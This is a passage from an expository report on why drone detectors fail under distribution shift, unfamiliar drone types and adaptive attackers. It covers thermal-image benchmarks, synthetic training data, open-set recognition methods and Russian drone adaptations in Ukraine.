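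Labelling practice also affects the results. CST's boxes fit tightly around the drone's body, Hamburg2's include the arms and blurred propellers, and LRDDv3's are looser. Under a stricter score that averages over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, the LRDDv3 detector's result on Hamburg2 fell from 0.746 to 0.358, while the Hamburg2 detector's fell only from 0.685 to 0.495, which put it ahead. These labelling differences are a form of concept shift, because the same pixels have a different correct answer in each collection. LRDDv3 also contains some boxes with little or no drone inside, so labelling errors explain part of the failure in its column.

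To compare the effect of data with that of network design, the group trained seven YOLO designs on CST, the largest with almost 14 times as many weights as the smallest. Their average precision on the CST test footage ranged from 0.648 to 0.759. When the group kept the design fixed and changed the training data, it ranged from 0.131 to 0.747. The choice of footage therefore mattered much more than the choice among these networks, though all seven belong to one family. The detector trained on CST itself scored the 0.747. The best of the other four was the LRDDv3 detector, which scored 0.426 despite having the fewest training frames of the five.

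The seven designs also show how much the miss rate depends on how readily a network raises an alarm. YOLOv8s, a smaller network, had the lowest miss rate at 41.9%, but 36.7% of its alarms were false. YOLOv8l had a miss rate of 53.7%, and 3.0% of its alarms were false.

### Walls, on-screen text and a change of contrast

The CST collection records the type of background in each sequence, so Lenhard and colleagues could break down the results by background for the YOLOv8l detector trained on it.

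| Background | Share of training frames | Average precision | Miss rate | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 9% | 0.999 | 11.9% | 1.3% |
| Sky | 7% | 0.986 | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Jungle | 4% | 0.779 | 58.2% | 0.9% |
| Mountains | 16% | 0.768 | 51.1% | 2.0% |
| Urban areas | 21% | 0.617 | 67.8% | 2.4% |
| Buildings | 43% | 0.573 | 64.3% | 11.1% |

Buildings were the most common background in the training data but had the lowest average precision, so giving those examples more weight probably wouldn't solve the problem. One cause is thermal crossover, when a drone and the surface behind it are at nearly the same temperature. The detector missed 65.3% of drones with thermal crossover and 37.7% of the rest. It also missed 70.5% of drones with a bounding box smaller than 64 pixels in area (an 8-by-8 square), compared with 34.3% of those between 256 and 1,024 pixels. The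 effects of thermal crossover and size overlap, and the group could not fully separate them.

Some errors came from the timestamps, compass headings or temperature scales that many thermal cameras and recorders write onto the picture. In CST test images, isolated characters set off false detections, and characters that overlapped a drone pulled the predicted box towards the text. The group suspects that the network had come to rely on features of the text. This would be a case of shortcut learning, in which a network uses a cue that accompanies the label in its training data but has no lasting connection with it. Such a cue can raise test scores on footage from the same collection but cause errors when a new camera puts its text elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that small bright characters resemble distant warm drones, which a few example images cannot rule out.

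A shift can also happen between frames. A thermal sensor typically records 12 to 16 bits per pixel, or thousands of brightness levels, which the camera compresses into 256 shades of grey. Automatic gain control adjusts the compression to the contents of each frame. If a hot engine enters the view, a drone's pixels can change shade even if its temperature stays the same. In a sequence from the Hamburg2 FLIR camera, the contrast of the whole picture suddenly changed, and the detector lost a drone it had been detecting. It did not find the drone again in the following frames, although the drone was still visible.

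Thermal footage also varies between cameras because each manufacturer processes it differently. In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) compared the brightness of several sets of images with their real test set. By their measure, real images from other recordings differed from the test set 63% as much as computer-generated images did.

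### Viewpoint, season and weather

Moving from one public collection to another changes many things at once. In *DrIFT*, Dadboud, Azad and colleagues (2024) built a collection meant to isolate individual changes, using both real footage and flight-simulator images. They marked sky, trees and ground in every validation image so they could score each background separately. They trained Faster R-CNN, an older type of network, on simulated winter images of drones against the sky, viewed from the ground. The table gives its average precision with a required overlap of 0.5.

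| Test images | Sky | Trees | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, camera on the ground, winter | 0.671 | 0.002 | 0.547 |
| Real, camera on the ground, winter | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Simulated, camera in the air, winter | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.024 |
| Simulated, camera in the air, autumn | 0.810 | 0.108 | 0.329 |
| Simulated, camera in the air, summer | 0.743 | 0.648 | 0.153 |

Putting trees behind the drone reduced the score from 0.671 to almost zero, even though the season, weather and camera position stayed the same. Training on real images did not prevent the drop. A second detector, trained on real footage of drones against the sky, scored 0.737 against sky and 0.005 against trees.

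Some changes improved detection. Seen from the air, drones were easier to detect in autumn and summer than in winter, the season shown in the training images. With the camera on the ground and sky in the background, the detector's score rose to 0.987 in simulated fog, compared with 0.758 in rain and 0.630 in snow. Fog may have hidden distracting detail, or the foggy images may have contained drones that were easier to detect. Because the weather conditions were tested on separate sets of images, the results don't show which explanation is right.

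*Beyond Clear Skies* (Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch, 2026) avoided that problem by rendering the same simulated scenes in different weather, with the drone, camera and buildings in identical positions. The detectors had been trained on clear-weather renderings and a smaller number of real images. On average, snow raised the miss rate by 15.8 percentage points and fog by 12.7, while the share of false alarms hardly changed. The separate test sets in *DrIFT* did not show this harm from fog for a camera on the ground. Falling leaves instead added false alarms, with little effect on overall accuracy.

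### Synthetic images as a remedy

*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews two main approaches to preparing a detector for unfamiliar conditions. Alignment trains the network to form similar internal representations of images from different settings. Diversification trains it on a wider range of images.

Dadboud and colleagues tried a version of alignment that uses unlabelled images from the new setting. They ran the detector several times with random parts switched off and mapped where its outputs varied. They trained a second network to identify which setting an image came from using these maps, while training the detector to make the maps indistinguishable. Average precision rose from 0.002 to 0.107 against trees but fell from 0.671 to 0.621 against sky. When the new images were real ones with sky backgrounds, the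 score for sky rose from 0.095 to 0.140. The method outperformed three others in most comparisons, but a detector at 0.140 is still far from usable. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that aligning whole images is difficult because the objects occupy so little of the picture that the background dominates the process.

The easiest way to diversify training images is to alter existing ones. In *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection*, Zamani and Abedini (2026) trained a small YOLO network on clear images and tested it on similar images with artificial fog. Without altered training images, its average precision was 0.405. Stitching four training images into one (mosaic) raised this to 0.587, with brightness adjustment almost switched off for this test. Cutting out drones and pasting them onto new backgrounds raised it only to 0.445. Zamani and Abedini conclude that the network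 had learned to use the unnatural edges left by pasting as a shortcut, and that fog then blurred those edges.

Rendering whole scenes lets an engineer control the weather, background and drone model, and the software labels every image automatically. Liiv and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,362 thermal-looking backgrounds and placed glowing 3D models of drones in front of them, producing 20,000 training images. They compared training on these with training on 100 real thermal images, and tested every detector on 3,000 other real ones. The scores below are the strict form of average precision for Faster R-CNN and the large versions of two recent networks.

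| Network | 20,000 synthetic | 100 real | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | 0.463 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| YOLOv13 | 0.382 | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.287 | 0.012 | 0.364 |

Every version of RF-DETR and YOLOv13 scored higher when trained on the 100 real images than on the 20,000 synthetic ones. Training on synthetic images first and real ones second raised scores by 0.015 to 0.063 over training on the real ones alone. Faster R-CNN gained much more, but from a score close to zero. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for the smallest differences. A likely reason for the gap between real and synthetic images is that the synthetic drones were too uniform in temperature. Real drones have hot and cool parts, and the sharpness of their thermal edges varied more than four times as much. Every test image contained exactly one drone and none contained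 a bird, so the scores are weak evidence about false alarms when no drone is present.

For *SimD3*, Pandat, Muvva and colleagues (2026) rendered 178,639 visible-light images, including birds of eight kinds and drones carrying boxes or guns. Their best network had an average precision of 0.975 on synthetic validation images. After they added real images from the DUT Anti-UAV collection to the training data, it scored 0.823 on that collection's test images. On two real collections absent from training, it scored 0.218 and 0.379. They did not report results for a network trained on the DUT images alone, so it is unclear how much the synthetic images contributed. Zamani and Abedini reached 0.869 on DUT with a small network and no rendered scenes, although differences in training make the two results only roughly comparable.

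*Beyond Clear Skies* trained seven YOLO networks on about 140,000 clear-weather renderings and 7,800 real DUT images, then trained them again with 55,187 added renderings of different seasons and weather. On LRDDv1, a real-world dataset not used in training, the added renderings raised average precision by between 0.104 and 0.141. The miss rate barely changed; for YOLOv8l it went from 47.0% to 46.8%. The detectors placed and ranked their boxes better, but they found few additional drones at the chosen threshold.

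On DUT, the miss rate fell by an average of 4.4 percentage points, and YOLOv8l's fell from 9.6% to 5.1%. The share of false alarms rose in six of the seven networks, so some of the improvement may come from networks raising alarms more readily. On a third collection, LRDDv2, all seven networks missed at least 61% of drones with or without the new images.

The added renderings also increased the amount of training data, so the group tested the effect of variety alone by replacing some clear-weather renderings with the same number showing varied weather. This helped on the group's own fixed-camera recordings but did not consistently help on the larger public collections. Varied-weather renderings seem useful when added to general training images, but are a poor substitute for them.

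Very small drones remained the hardest to detect. A network designed to detect camouflaged drones, trained with the weather images, missed 73.5% of the smallest drones in LRDDv2. Dividing each picture into overlapping tiles to process them at higher resolution cut this to 43.4%, but raised the share of false alarms from 23.5% to 42.6% and the processing time from 12 milliseconds to more than 50.

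To test a real change of season, the group filmed from the same positions in summer and winter. At one site, the added images lowered the camouflage network's winter miss rate from 20.8% to 16.4%. In summer its miss rate rose slightly, from 31.3% to 32.6%, while the share of false alarms fell from 8.3% to 0.4%. But the real test sets contain almost no visible snowfall, rain or fog, so it is still untested whether rendered snowstorms help a detector in a real one.

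## Drones the classifier was never trained on

The detectors in the last section lost familiar kinds of drone when the background, camera or weather changed. New kinds of drone are a separate problem, and they appear quickly in wartime. Ukraine's Defence Ministry codified (formally approved) 413 new uncrewed aerial systems in the first half of 2026, more than two a day, according to *RfAI-3*, a product announcement from the counter-drone equipment maker DroneShield (not the research proposal DroneShield-AI). A classifier finished in January 2026 has no category for any of these systems.

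### A forced choice, often with high confidence

Suppose a radio classifier has three categories: Wi-Fi router, DJI Mavic and DJI Phantom. A home-built drone flies past, and the classifier's raw outputs are 6 for router, 2 for Mavic and 1 for Phantom. Softmax turns these into scores of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007, so the system logs a router and raises no alarm.

None of the three outputs stands for "something else", and because the scores add up to 1, the highest is always at least one third. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. Subtracting 10 from each gives −4, −8 and −9, which suggests a poor match with all three categories, yet the scores stay the same. Doubling the original numbers to 12, 4 and 2 raises the router score to 0.9996. An unfamiliar signal with unusually strong features can therefore score higher than a real router.

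A classifier that must assign every object to a known category can miss an unfamiliar drone if the closest match is a harmless category. If every category were a type of drone, it would name the wrong model but still raise an alarm.

Open-set recognition asks the classifier to reject such inputs. Let K be the set of known classes and U the set of unknown ones, with no class in both. Every training example x has a label y in K, while test examples can come from K or U. The goal is a classifier f with

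f(x) = y if y is in K, and f(x) = "unknown" if y is in U.

A classifier that rejected every input would reject all the unknown ones but identify none of the known ones, so a test has to report both the share of unknown inputs rejected and the accuracy on known inputs. An engineer can estimate only the accuracy from training data.

### How OpenMax adds an "unknown" class

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that works on an already trained network.

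The method starts by finding a centre for each class. An engineer runs the training examples through the network, keeps the ones it classifies correctly, and records the list of raw scores, one per class, for each example. Averaging these lists over the router examples gives the centre of the router class. The method uses the whole list because the scores of related classes tend to rise together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales, so an image that raises only the hammerhead score is suspicious.

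The engineer then measures how far each router example lies from the centre, takes the largest distances (Bendale and Boult used 20), and fits a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values. For a new input at distance d, the curve gives

F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − τ) / λ)^κ) if d is greater than τ, and 0 otherwise,

where τ, λ and κ set the curve's starting point, width and shape. A value near 0 means that the distance is ordinary for a router. A value near 1 means that hardly any real router lies so far out.

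Suppose τ is 3, λ is 2 and κ is 2, and the home-built drone lies 6.5 units from the router centre. F is then about 0.95. OpenMax moves that fraction of the router's raw 6 to a new "unknown" class, leaving about 0.3 for router and 5.7 for unknown. Mavic and Phantom stay at 2 and 1. Softmax over the four numbers gives "unknown" a score of 0.96. For a real router with the same raw numbers but a distance of 2.5, OpenMax would move nothing, and the router score would fall only from 0.976 to 0.973. This example corrects only the leading class, but Bendale and Boult corrected the top ten, applying smaller corrections to lower-ranked classes. They also rejected any input whose highest final score was below a threshold.

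The arithmetic works only if the highest raw number is positive. If the raw numbers were −4, −8 and −9, shrinking the −4 towards zero would make "router" more likely.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained to recognise 1,000 categories of photograph. The 80,000 test images included 15,000 from categories absent from training and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns that the network misclassified with high confidence. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. Fitting the curve to more than 20 distances led OpenMax to reject more unknown images, but also more known ones. It often failed when an unknown category closely resembled a known one, as when both were species of shark. A new drone that reuses the radio link from its manufacturer's earlier model could pose the same problem.

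### Simpler cut-offs

An energy threshold uses the raw numbers before softmax discards their overall level:

energy score = log(sum of exp(z_j) over all categories j).

The score is 6.0 for the raw numbers 6, 2 and 1, and −4.0 for −4, −8 and −9. A threshold of zero would therefore reject the second signal but still accept the home-built drone in the first example, because that drone's features strongly resemble a router's.

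A distance threshold needs only class centres and a cut-off. In *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026) measured distance relative to each class's spread, so signals could be farther from the centre of a loosely scattered class and still be accepted. They set the cut-off at the average distance of the class's members plus three standard deviations, which rejects well under 1% of genuine members if those distances follow a normal curve. OpenMax instead fits the outer tail of the distances directly and uses the result to adjust the class scores.

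Known examples determine how many familiar signals the system rejects, but how many unfamiliar ones it catches depends on where new drones fall in the network's feature space. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) notes that OpenMax doesn't improve the network's features. If the network gives two drones the same features, no cut-off can separate them.

### Three tests with held-out types

In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (August 2025), Gao, Zeng and colleagues tried to improve the features themselves. They used contrastive learning, which trains a network to place signals of the same class close together and signals of different classes far apart. They then generated artificial signals with a second network and used the ones the classifier got wrong as stand-ins for unknown drones. They retrained only the classifier's last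 layer on these signals and applied OpenMax.

The data came from DroneRFa, a public collection of radio signals from 24 types of drone and controller, plus background. Background and 19 of the types counted as known. The five unknown types were the DJI Phantom 3, VBar, Skydroid T10 and two Futaba models. The table compares the paper's method with alternatives on the same data.

| Method | Known signals classified correctly | Unknown signals rejected |
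|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 99.4% | 0% |
| Full method | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Same features, plain OpenMax | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| S3R, an earlier radio method | 90.9% | 99.2% |
| Same features, rejection rule from UIOS | 94.0% | 0% |
| Full method without noise removal | 94.6% | 65.0% |

Rejecting unknown signals lowered the full method's accuracy on known signals by about four percentage points. S3R caught more unknowns, but its accuracy on three known drone types fell below 80%. UIOS, a method from medical imaging, rejected 93.9% of unknowns with its own network but none when Gao and colleagues applied its rule to their network.

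Removing stretches with little signal mattered far more for unknown drones than for known ones. Without this noise removal, accuracy on known signals fell by half a percentage point, while rejection of unknown ones fell by 31 points. A test on known drones alone would have shown almost none of that loss.

*Model-Agnostic Open-Set Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection for Reliable UAV Perception* (Loukovitis, Arsenos and colleagues, September 2025) describes a detector for cameras carried by aircraft. It was trained on aeroplanes and helicopters, with drones as the unknown class. The detector accepted an object as known only if the object's softmax score was high enough and its features pointed clearly to one class. The area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that the system scores a random known aircraft as more familiar than a random drone, was 0.982. Softmax alone reached 0.916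 and the energy score 0.870.

The best version also constrained the network's weights so that changes in the image produced corresponding changes in its features. Its average precision on known aircraft was lower than that of the ordinary softmax network on the validation images (0.517 against 0.541) but higher on the test images that included drones (0.569 against 0.526).

When the detector was trained on artificially degraded images and tested on real flight footage, the area under the ROC curve fell to 0.874, which means the chance of ranking a drone as more familiar than a known aircraft rose from 1.8% to 12.6%. These figures cover only objects that the detector boxed. The researchers also discarded boxes with softmax scores below 0.2, which they describe as mostly redundant or failed detections. Without this filter, the area on the benchmark was at most 0.85. The filter would also remove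 a faint new drone from the operator's screen if it scored below 0.2.

In their March 2026 study, Liu and colleagues used 24 drone types from another public collection of radio signals, 18 known to the classifier and 6 unknown. They show the results in a table of true and assigned classes and describe the unknown signals as successfully rejected, but give no figure for the overall rejection rate or the loss of accuracy on known types.

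### What five or six unknown types can establish

Thousands of radio slices from five drone types are a sample of only five types. Even if a detector reliably rejected all five, and they were a random sample of future drones, it could still fail on up to 45% of new types, at 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues used one fixed split of the 134,596 ways to choose six types from 24, and they list testing other splits as a next step.

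The radio tests also drew known and unknown signals from the same collection. In DroneRFa, 15 types of drone hovered indoors, five metres from the receiver. Gao and colleagues left out the medium and long distances because some signals there were too weak or missing. In the field, the signal from a familiar drone a kilometre away could lie farther from its class centre than the signal from a new drone nearby, so the system might reject the familiar drone and accept the new one. The camera study's results fell on real flights, which is consistent with this concern, though that study used a different sensor.

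Similar problems can arise when the known classes come from different sources. *Conditional-Hierarchical Open-Set Deep Learning for Robust Radio Signals Intelligence* (2026) first separates flying transmitters from ground ones, which could help an operator even when the drone model is unknown. But its drone signals are recorded and its ground signals are synthetic, so a network might learn to tell recordings from simulations rather than flying transmitters from ground ones.

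Here too, rarity can make most alarms false. The precision that Gao and colleagues report implies that their system wrongly labeled about 4.8% of known signals "unknown". If one signal in 1,000 came from an unknown type, only about 2% of the "unknown" labels would be correct.

### Why no method can reject every unknown

Better features and more data cannot remove the problem entirely. Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues proved this in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). Let α be the share of inputs that come from unknown classes. The overall error is

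(1 − α) × error on known classes + α × error on unknown classes.

The group calls rejection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on known classes, approaches the lowest error its family of rules can achieve as the training data grow. The algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unknown data in a given collection. The group proved that no algorithm can do so if the collection includes every possible combination.

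Training data cannot show whether a classifier should accept or reject signals that a known drone and a new one share. Suppose a new drone contains the same radio module as a Mavic, so their signals are indistinguishable, and a fraction α of the signals received come from the new drone. Accepting them all as Mavic signals gives an error of α, and rejecting them all gives 1 − α. Accepting is better if α is 0.1, and rejecting is better if α is 0.9, but the training data are identical in both cases. Friendly and hostile drones of the same model overlap in this way.

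A second theorem shows that rejection is still not learnable in general when known and unknown classes never overlap. It assumes that the family of rules has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), that for any given input, some rule in the family could reject it, and that there is no limit on how many different inputs a rule can accept. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the data don't show whether a gap belongs to a known or an unknown class.

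Without overlap, the guarantee holds for standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital inputs meet that condition, but a 775-by-775-point spectrogram, the size Gao and colleagues used, has more than 10^1,400,000 possible versions at 256 brightness levels. The guarantee therefore has little practical value.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved that rejecting unknown inputs is learnable if they keep a minimum distance from known ones, although the amount of data needed may vary from case to case without an upper limit. If the known data also lie within a region of limited size, a single amount of data is enough for every case. The paper proves similar results for non-overlapping classes whose probabilities vary smoothly.

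These theorems show that a guarantee needs an assumption about drones nobody has recorded yet. An engineer cannot check the assumed minimum distance using known drones, and an opponent may deliberately build a drone that violates it. The theorems concern guarantees across whole collections of cases, so they don't predict that a given detector will miss a given drone.

### Turning rejected signals into new classes

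Once a system has rejected enough signals, an engineer can look for new types among them. Liu and colleagues did this with k-means clustering, which assigns each signal to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its signals, and repeats. They chose k by how compact and well separated the clusters were.

The clusters had a purity of 0.921, meaning that 92.1% of signals belonged to the most common true type in their cluster. Splitting a type across several clusters does not lower purity, and putting every signal in its own cluster would give a purity of 1. Two of the six unknown types were split across clusters. The researchers attribute one split to differences between hovering, recording and navigating, and think the other probably came from changes in the radio environment.

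The classifier was then trained on up to 60 signals from each new class. When the training data included no examples from the old classes, accuracy was 98.7% on the new classes but fell to zero on the old ones, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Adding five stored signals from each old class restored accuracy on the old classes to 100%. The new classes were all added at once, so this result doesn't show what happens after a long series of updates.

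Clustering mistakes carry over into that training. If one drone becomes two classes, the classifier may split its score between them, leaving both below the alarm threshold. If a drone and a new router share a cluster that an analyst labels harmless, later drones of that type will match a known harmless class, and the system will neither flag them as unknown nor raise an alarm.

A few wrong signals in a class can loosen its cut-off. Suppose a class has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a single feature, and its upper cut-off is three standard deviations above the average, at 3. If 5% of its signals come from another type centred at 10, the average rises to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 2.4, which moves the cut-off to 7.7. The class then accepts many signals it should reject. Liu and colleagues' procedure filters out impure clusters, but calculating purity requires the true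 labels, which a field system lacks.

Someone therefore has to identify each cluster, which takes time. Barton (2025) reports in *DSEI 2025* that the Danish company MyDefence introduced software that lets customers add their own drone signatures, because some needed new ones much faster than the company could supply them.

DroneShield says its RfAI-3 software, released in July 2026, detects drones that nobody has catalogued. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Why counter-drone systems need to detect what they don't recognize*, the software finds the signals present and compares them with known signatures. If nothing matches, it creates a new signature, shows it to the operator with a confidence assessment, and can use it as a reference later. The magazine cautions that an unfamiliar signal may come from equipment unrelated to drones.

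In its announcement, DroneShield advertises "no exploitable gap" but gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or test data. It also acknowledges that drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable are hard to detect by their control link.

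## Attackers who change their drones in response

Some of the unfamiliar drones in the last section exist because manufacturers keep improving their products, and others because an opponent noticed which drones were getting through. A camera's poor performance in snow doesn't make snow more likely, but an attacker who sees one kind of drone reach its target will send more of that kind.

### The cheapest change that works

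Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described this situation as a game. The defender moves first by fixing a classifier. The attacker has an object x that the classifier would catch, and can turn it into a different object x′ at a cost W(x, x′). The attacker's best move is

the x′ with the lowest W(x, x′) among those the classifier labels harmless,

and it is worth making only if it costs less than the attacker gains by getting through. A spammer, for instance, won't rewrite an advertisement so thoroughly that it no longer sells anything.

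The group used spam as its test case. Its filter, a naive Bayes classifier, gave each word points according to how much more often it appeared in spam than in ordinary mail, and blocked a message if the total exceeded a threshold. If a message is 3 points over the threshold and each innocent word the spammer adds takes off half a point, six added words will get it through. If each added word costs the spammer 1 unit and a delivered message is worth 20, the spammer still gains 14 units.

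The group played this game with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They compared the ordinary filter with one that allowed for tampering. For each message it received, the second filter worked out which spam messages a spammer could have altered to produce it.

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the filter that expects tampering |
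|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, with long words costing more | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter, though unchanged, went from missing a fifth of the spam to missing all of it. The other filter did much better, but the set-up favoured it because it was given the spammer's exact costs and gains, while the spammer assumed that the filter was still the ordinary one.

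When the group let both sides keep adapting in the word-adding experiment, neither settled on a fixed strategy. Spammers added innocent words to so much spam that the next filter treated those words as signs of spam. Spammers then dropped them, the following filter treated them as innocent again, and the defender's results swung between two levels. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods for data that drift over time don't solve the problem, because they don't account for drift that depends on the classifier.

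*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) drops the earlier assumption that the attacker wants exactly the opposite of what the defender wants. This suits drone attacks, because an army trying to hit a power station cares about its own costs and may not care how often the defender's alarms are false. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a review, calls it unrealistic in security settings to assume that each side knows the other's payoffs. Armies don't publish their alarm thresholds, but an attacker can learn a good deal by recording which drones arrived.

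### What past averages leave open

A detector's average result on past drones puts surprisingly little limit on what such an attacker can do. Let m be the overall miss rate in a test and q the share of test drones that belong to one type. The misses of that type can't outnumber all the misses, so

miss rate for the type ≤ m / q.

If the overall miss rate is 12.5%, a type that made up half the test drones has a miss rate of at most 25%. If a type made up 12.5% or less of the test drones, the detector could have missed every drone of that type. The overall miss rate gives no information about types that were absent from the test.

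Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of an old type of drone and 40% of a new one. While the new type makes up 5% of the drones, overall detection is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.875, or about 0.88.

When the new type's share rises to 66%, it is

0.34 × 0.90 + 0.66 × 0.40 = 0.57.

The detector now misses 430 of every 1,000 drones instead of 125, even though the classifier is the same. If the attacker switches over completely, it misses 600.

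An engineer who knew both detection rates could have predicted this, but the new type's rate is hard to measure from the early data. A test with 1,000 drones would include only 50 of the new type. If the detector caught 20 of them, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.26 and 0.54, and the forecast detection rate for the later mix would range from 0.48 to 0.66.

Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on the new type's price. An attacker with a fixed budget could buy 1,000 old drones, of which 100 would escape detection. If the new type costs twice as much, the same budget buys 500, of which 300 would escape. By this measure, the new type is the better buy until it costs six times as much as the old one.

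*Evaluation of Classifiers* (Cárdenas and Baras, 2006) recommends judging a security system by how it performs under the worst attack its opponent can carry out. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker controls only how often attacks occur. The detector catches 75% of attacks and raises an alarm on half of the harmless inputs. An operator who always trusts it is wrong 25% of the time if every input is an attack and 50% of the time if none is. An operator who ignores the detector at random one time in five, and assumes there is no attack, is still wrong 40% of the time, but the attacker can't raise that rate by changing how often attacks occur.

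Such a guarantee covers only the attacks the analyst thought of. Cárdenas and Baras warn that an attacker will start by violating the classifier's assumptions. A drone maker can change the engine as well as the number of flights, and nobody has a complete list of possible engines.

### Jet engines over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best public record of attackers changing their drones in response to defences, though it documents detection poorly. Russia's main long-range attack drone has been the Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia also builds under the name Geran. The standard version has a piston engine and a propeller, flies at about 185 kilometres an hour and is very loud.

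Ukraine built a network of microphones to detect that noise. According to TWZ's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones*, the US general James Hecker in early 2024 described it as having about 6,000 sensors, each comparable to a mobile phone with an added microphone. The sensors picked up passing Shaheds, and their combined data directed mobile gun teams to meet them. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a note from NATO's assistance mission for Ukraine, puts one network, Sky Fortress, at about 14,000 sensors priced at $400 to $1,000 each. It mentions one attack in which Ukraine intercepted 80 of 84 drones, but it doesn't report how many drones the microphones detected. The note relies on press articles and was prepared with help from AI.

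Russia then turned to drones with jet engines. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, Ukrainian air defences recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a presidential adviser, wrote that Russia had sent more than 2,500 by 30 August 2026, compared with roughly 1,500 in July. He didn't say when the count began, but it almost certainly covers August alone, because the same article gives about 1,400 for the months up to June, and a running total for the year would already have reached 2,900 by the end of July. On that reading, the monthly number rose from an average of 15 in 2025 to more than 2,500 in August 2026.

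Other officials give different numbers. Prime Minister Serhii Koretskyi put the August figure at only about 530 (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). That is hard to reconcile with President Zelensky's statement that Russia fired about 800 in four days at the end of August. Perhaps the prime minister was counting something narrower.

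The share of jets also varies by period. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports an industry official's estimate of about 15% for June. In mid-August the Air Force's spokesman said that jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some strikes, but that propeller versions still outnumbered them overall. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) counts 6,421 drones in November's night attacks, about 44% of them jets. The 66% in the hypothetical example is therefore closer to the share of jets in a heavy raid than to the average for a month.

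### Why Russia made each change

The reporting suggests that Russia switched to jet-powered drones to outrun Ukraine's interceptors, not to fool its microphones. By May 2026, Ukraine was intercepting up to about 95% of the propeller drones, largely with small interceptor drones that cost around $2,300 each, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. The newer jets reach 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, which let them outrun these interceptors, the cheapest layer of the defence.

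Russia made other changes to resist jamming. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes drones that compare the ground with stored pictures, so they depend less on satellite signals. Small drones near the front often trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and leaves no radio link to jam. Koretskyi spoke of "tens of thousands" of these drones. The cable also leaves nothing for a radio receiver to detect, whether or not the designers intended this.

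Russia sends decoy drones along with armed ones to saturate Ukraine's defences, according to an analysis by the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, which Breaking Defense summarises in *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably*. A classifier that reports a decoy as a drone is correct, but the defender may still waste an interceptor on it.

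A quiet final approach is the clearest candidate for a change meant to evade detection. Vivdych (2026), in *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past*, reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, that the tactic may get jet drones past some acoustic sensors. The assessment gives no measurements of the effect.

| Change | Main purpose | Consequence for detection |
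|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | Outrun interceptors | Different sound, less warning time, more heat |
| Image-based navigation | Resist jamming | None obvious |
| Fibre-optic cable | Resist jamming | No control signal for a radio receiver |
| Decoys | Saturate the defence | More genuine detections to sort through |
| Quiet final approach | Possibly to avoid acoustic detection | Possibly more misses by microphones |

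Speed can make an acoustic warning less useful, even if the classifier recognises the jet. Suppose a microphone picks up both kinds of drone at 5 kilometres. The sound takes about 15 seconds to arrive. By then, a propeller drone flying straight towards the microphone at 185 kilometres an hour is about 83 seconds away, while a jet at 500 kilometres an hour is about 21 seconds away. Sensors placed farther out along the route can recover some of the lost warning time.

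No public source gives separate detection rates for jets and propeller drones. The published figures are interception rates, which also depend on whether the defence had a weapon that could reach the target. In one week in late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and neutralised 91% of the other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The jets' speed alone could explain the gap.

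Interception rates set a floor on detection rates, because a crew normally has to detect a drone before shooting it down. If the launch count is complete, Ukraine's sensors together must have detected at least 77% of that week's jets, so the 0.40 in the hypothetical example is not an estimate for the Ukrainian defence as a whole. The microphones alone may have detected far fewer than 77% of the jets, or more. The launch count may also omit drones that nobody detected, a problem discussed in the next section.

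### Radio interference in an office

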